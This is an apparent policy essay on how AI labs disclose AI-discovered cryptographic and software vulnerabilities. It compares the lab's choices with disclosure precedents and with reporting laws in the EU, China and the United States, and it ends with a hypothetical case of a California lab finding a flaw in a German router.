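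The public had heard rumours first. A group of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had set up a website offering to review new attacks and advise on disclosing them, with a link to a "forthcoming statement". *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how speculation grew until, on 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, the common modern version of RSA. Nobody had produced evidence of that. The group's eventual statement instead assessed Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography.

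On 2 December US agencies confirmed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, yet the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to resist quantum computers, and the labs say the methods don't share the weaknesses. The two messages sounded contradictory to people who knew nothing else. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

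The two messages are compatible, because replacing cryptography takes years. The labs had planned to take several years to move their own systems, but are now moving them in the first half of 2027. That date is probably the most useful thing they published, because other operators can infer from it how seriously the people who know the details take the weaknesses. The advice also hints to attackers that the weaknesses are in the older methods, but every capable attacker was already studying those.

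Anthropic had handled an earlier finding very differently, publishing full technical details and demonstration code in July 2026 for an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method that NIST was still evaluating. Disclosing a weakness harms nobody if people have not yet adopted the method, and the other evaluators needed the details.

### The objection from peer review

Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and published what they learned. Keeping attacks secret weakens that process. Other researchers can't check the December findings for mistakes, test whether the replacement standards have a related weakness, or find out whether the attack is worse than its discoverers think. They have to rely on the labs and governments. Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026,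 *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). But his agency is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service, and like the NSA it serves a government that also breaks codes.

The reply is that a zero-knowledge proof or a few trusted reviewers can establish that a result is true, which is all most users need to know before they replace their systems. I think that is right for users but only partly right for science, because nobody can build on a proof that hides its contents.

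Reviewers can do more, because they see the method and can look for related weaknesses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group could do this for the December findings, though the labs' joint statement mentions no independent review. The labs cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They use it to defend testing their models, but it also supports letting more cryptographers see the results.

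### When the remedy is replacement

| Finding | What users had to replace | Whether a replacement was ready | What the finders published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | Processors | No, only partial defences | Full papers |
| ROCA | Keys, and some chips | For many devices | A warning and a test, then the method |
| DeepMind's RSA-1024 papers | Short keys | For years | Both methods |
| HAWK | Nothing, as it was only a candidate | Not needed | The method and demonstration code |
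| The December findings | Older cryptography across the internet | Yes, but installing it takes years | That the weaknesses exist |

A fair timetable for such flaws needs two dates, one for the warning and one for the method. The warning should come as soon as people can act on it, even if they can act only by not buying more of the faulty product. With encryption there is a further reason to hurry, because attackers can record messages now and read them once they have a working attack. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule of thumb for this. Users are already in trouble if

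m + s > z

where m is the number of years the replacement takes, s is how long the messages must stay secret, and z is how long attackers need before they can break the old method. Suppose a hospital needs three years to change its systems, its records must stay private for 20 years, and attackers are ten years away. The total is 23 years, so some of the records it sends today will become readable too early. For most signatures s is close to zero, because a forgery is useful only while people still trust the key. That gives the hospital seven years to spare.

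The date for publishing the method should depend on how many users have made the change, what the attack costs, and how likely others are to find it. Two labs separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that the December findings won't stay secret for long. The labs can't wait for every user, because some old devices will never change, but setting no date would repeat CERT/CC's early mistake with slow vendors. They could commit to reconsidering publication in mid-2027, when their own migration is due to end, and publish fingerprints of the findings now so that outsiders can later check what they knew.

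## Reporting laws in the European Union, China and the United States

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptographic findings before telling the public, apparently by choice. In Europe and China, the law now partly determines who hears about a flaw and how soon. Most of the legal duties fall on the product's maker. A lab that finds a flaw in another company's software has few duties, though its report can create some for the company that receives it.

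### What a maker must report in the EU

Article 14 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has applied since 11 September 2026. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, from routers to password managers. A maker must report a flaw once it learns that attackers are using it. The test, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. The company then files three reports:

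- **Within 24 hours of becoming aware:** an early warning, which lists the EU countries where the company knows the product is on sale.
- **Within 72 hours of becoming aware:** general information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, and anything users can do to protect themselves.
- **Within 14 days after a fix or stopgap is available:** a description of the flaw and its severity, details of the fix, and whatever the company knows about the attackers.

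The company sends its reports through an online platform to ENISA and to one national response team, normally in the country where the company makes its security decisions. That team forwards them to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. The company must also tell affected users about the flaw, and the national team may do so if the company is slow.

Volunteers who maintain a free library have no such duty, because the Act covers only software supplied commercially. Foundations and other organisations that support commercially used open-source projects will have to report from 11 December 2027, to the extent that they help develop the software.

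Companies don't have to search their old products for attacks. *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the reporting period starts when the company learns of an attack, even if it learns from a customer complaint or a news story. The duty to report continues after the company stops supporting a product. But the final report is due only after a fix or stopgap exists, so it may never be due for an old router that nobody will repair.

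### The first three months

Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a press release from the German digital industry's association, said the day before the reporting duty began that only three in ten companies were prepared. ENISA opened the platform on time, but only in English and without a way for companies' systems to file reports automatically. The platform's countdown to the second report also wrongly allowed 48 hours from the early warning, so a company that sent its warning after two hours could appear overdue after 50 hours instead of 72.

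A more important limitation for AI labs is that the platform accepts only compulsory reports from makers. The Act lets anyone voluntarily report any flaw, whether or not attackers are using it, but ENISA has postponed voluntary reporting on the platform. The agency tells anyone else who finds a flaw to contact a national team directly.

In its first assessment, reported on 1 December, the German government said that reporting worked but that there were gaps in testing bodies and capacity (heise online, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A month earlier, *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz* (Seyfferth, 2026) described a German bill that would make the country's cybersecurity agency the supervisor for these products and give it 141 posts. Two deadlines had already passed by then. Nobody outside the authorities can yet judge whether the reports have helped defenders, and ENISA's first report on trends isn't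 due until September 2028.

### A store of unpatched flaws

In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the reporting duty. They objected that dozens of government bodies would learn about flaws within a day of the maker finding out, often before anyone had a fix. Governments might use the reports for spying, and thieves would have an obvious reason to target the agencies holding them. The experts also feared that makers would become less willing to work with researchers. They wanted lawmakers to drop the duty or, failing that, to require reports only after a fix, exempt good-faith research, and ban the use of reports for intelligence or attacks.

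The final Act exempts flaws found through good-faith research, and it doesn't require a full description until there is a fix or stopgap. A national team may delay forwarding a report for as long as strictly necessary, for example while the finder and maker coordinate disclosure. The European Commission adopted detailed conditions for these delays in December 2025. In rarer cases, ENISA receives only an outline. One ground is that, as far as anyone knows, attackers have used the flaw in only one EU country, which is presumably true of many flaws in the first 72 hours.

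ENISA must also follow strict security rules when it shares information about unpatched flaws, and may share it only with people who need it. AISLE (2026), the company whose researcher tested small models on flaws that Mythos Preview found, announced in September that it had used AI to review the platform's code. Such a review can find errors in the platform, but it can't stop an official from misusing a report.

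The European Union did not accept the experts' other two demands. Companies still have to report before a fix exists, and the reporting articles don't ban the use of reports for intelligence. A report on a product sold in all 27 member states could also go to 27 national teams and ENISA. If each had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%.

A leak would do less harm than the theft of EternalBlue, because the Act does not require a working exploit and somebody is already attacking the flaw. But the experts wrote before models could make much use of a hint, and a 72-hour report contains more information than Chainguard says it had in the PHP case. A short, vague report is therefore more dangerous now than it was in 2023.

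The store should at least stay small. If it received one report for each exploited flaw that Google counted from January to August 2026, it would get about 18 reports a month. Another thousand flaws found by an AI lab would add to that total only if attackers used them.

### China's 48-hour rule

China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since 1 September 2021, require the maker of a product to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The report covers the product, the affected versions, the technical characteristics of the flaw and the harm it could do. If AI models find thousands of flaws in Chinese products, the ministry's collection of reported flaws will grow by thousands.

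The rules encourage outside finders to report to the ministry but do not require it. They do restrict what finders publish:

- A finder may not publish a flaw before the maker offers a fix. If the finder thinks early publication is necessary, the finder must assess the case with the maker and report to the authorities, who decide.
- Nobody may publish or supply programs designed for exploiting flaws to endanger networks.
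- Nobody may exaggerate a flaw's danger, or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.
- A finder who publishes a flaw must publish the fix or protective advice at the same time.

Some of China's rules are close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. The main difference is that when a maker does nothing, Project Zero can publish on a date it has chosen, while a finder in China needs the authorities' agreement to publish. No Chinese lab could therefore copy Project Zero's policy. Makers in China have a legal duty to repair flaws promptly, which may partly replace the pressure of a deadline.

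*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry's reports reach China's national emergency response team, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. The Ministry of State Security is an intelligence service that also runs hacking operations. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the new rules.

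The study is good evidence of access, but it doesn't trace any particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Microsoft's inference is weaker, since a rise in zero-days could have other causes. Still, an intelligence service that can read about unpatched flaws has a strong reason to use them, and its attacks would leave little evidence of where it learned of them.

Companies learned what the ministry expected from its response to a critical flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many Java programs use to record events. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud found the flaw and reported it to Log4j's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November 2021. The flaw became public on 9 December, and attacks followed on a huge scale. Later that month, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership on threat information for six months because the company had not promptly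 reported the flaw to it.

Alibaba had not made Log4j, and the rules explicitly allow finders to tell a foreign maker. Perhaps the ministry treated Alibaba as a maker because its own products contained Log4j, or expected more from Alibaba as a partner. Either way, a Chinese company that finds a serious flaw now has reason to tell the ministry even when the rules don't clearly require it. If Alibaba had told the ministry within 48 hours of writing to Apache, the ministry would have known about the flaw almost two weeks before the public.

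### The American order

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report flaws they hold. No general federal law requires a company or a finder to report an ordinary software flaw. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on cooperation instead. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, to find and validate flaws, and to set priorities for repairs.

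A clearinghouse could reduce duplicate reports, which no single lab can do because it can't know what its rivals have reported. But if it did this well, it would hold many flaws that attackers don't yet know about, which would make it a more attractive target than the EU's platform. Taking part is voluntary, so labs can withhold any flaws they don't trust it with.

The order doesn't specify how long the clearinghouse may keep a flaw, or whether the NSA may use one for spying. It does require confidentiality and limits on use when a lab lends the government a model, and the same protections should apply to the flaws that a model finds.

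The order also invites labs to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a voluntary review, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The government may therefore learn more about a model's abilities than the public does.

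The order also gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance. CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, so they can't require a lab to report or withhold anything. Its 2026 guide to coordinated disclosure is only advice for private companies, though the doubts CISA raises there about long embargoes apply especially well to flaws found by AI.

| | EU | China | United States |
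|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The maker | The maker | Nobody, in general |
| Which flaws | Those that attackers are using | Any the maker learns about | None |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours | None |
| Who receives the report | A national team and ENISA | The industry ministry | The clearinghouse, if a participant chooses |
| Limits on what a finder publishes | None in the Act | Wait for a fix or official agreement; no attack tools | None in the order |

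### What labs must publish about their models

Other laws cover capability reports. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report when they release a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish their framework for managing these risks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from using their models internally.

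SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Attacks that a criminal directs personally, using exploits written by a model, may fall outside this definition. So a lab could comply with SB 53 and publish little about how well its model builds exploits.

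The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter lists cyber offence, including automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. A lab that signs this chapter sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report by the time it puts a model on the European market, with a short extension in some cases. It publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

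SB 53 and the code also differ on redaction. Under SB 53, a lab may remove details from published documents to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An unpatched flaw in another company's browser would presumably count as a public safety matter, since the cybersecurity ground covers only the lab's own cybersecurity. Under the code, the public summary can leave out anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the AI Office gets the full report unless national security law requires redactions.

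The full report could itself reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed, because the code calls for at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Some samples could come from a test like the one in which GPT-5.5 found the Firefox flaw. Before sending the report, a lab should check its samples for real flaws and agree with the AI Office on how to handle any it finds.

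Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a lab to list the flaws its model has found or to publish fingerprints of them. Anthropic therefore chose for itself how much detail to include in its April report on Mythos Preview.

### A California lab and a German router

Suppose a lab in California buys a home router made by a company in Munich and uses its model to test it. The model finds a flaw that lets an outsider take control of the router. The dates below are invented, and the last column covers only legal duties.

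| Date in 2027 | Event | The company must | The lab must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The model finds the flaw | Do nothing, as it doesn't know | Do nothing |
| 2 February | The lab tells the company privately | Send no report, as nobody has attacked | Do nothing |
| 10 February, 09:00 | The company confirms an attack on a customer | Warn the authorities by 09:00 on 11 February, report more by 09:00 on 13 February, and inform affected users | Do nothing |
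| 20 February | The company releases a fix | Send the final report by 6 March | Do nothing |

Evidence of real attacks would start the company's 24-hour reporting period, but the lab's own demonstration doesn't, because the lab isn't a malicious actor. If the lab noticed criminals using its model against these routers and told the company, that message could start the period. The lab could also tell a national team, which would then have to inform the company without undue delay.

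From 11 December 2027, the company will also have to repair flaws without delay, even ones nobody is attacking, and publish a description once a fix is available. In justified cases, it may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the fix. If the flaw is in a component such as Lantern, the company will have to tell Lantern's maintainer and share any repair it has written.

SB 53 doesn't apply to the lab's discovery, because finding a flaw isn't one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state. The lab would have duties under Article 14 if attackers exploited a flaw in software that the lab itself sells in Europe. It also has to obey computer-crime law, which is a good reason to test a router it owns rather than someone else's.

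None of these laws sets when the lab may publish, so the date depends on the lab's own policy. If the company also makes or sells the router through a Chinese subsidiary, China's rules may require it to report the flaw to the ministry by 4 February, six days before the first known attack and 16 days before the fix. A lab should therefore ask who else will receive its report before it sends a working exploit.
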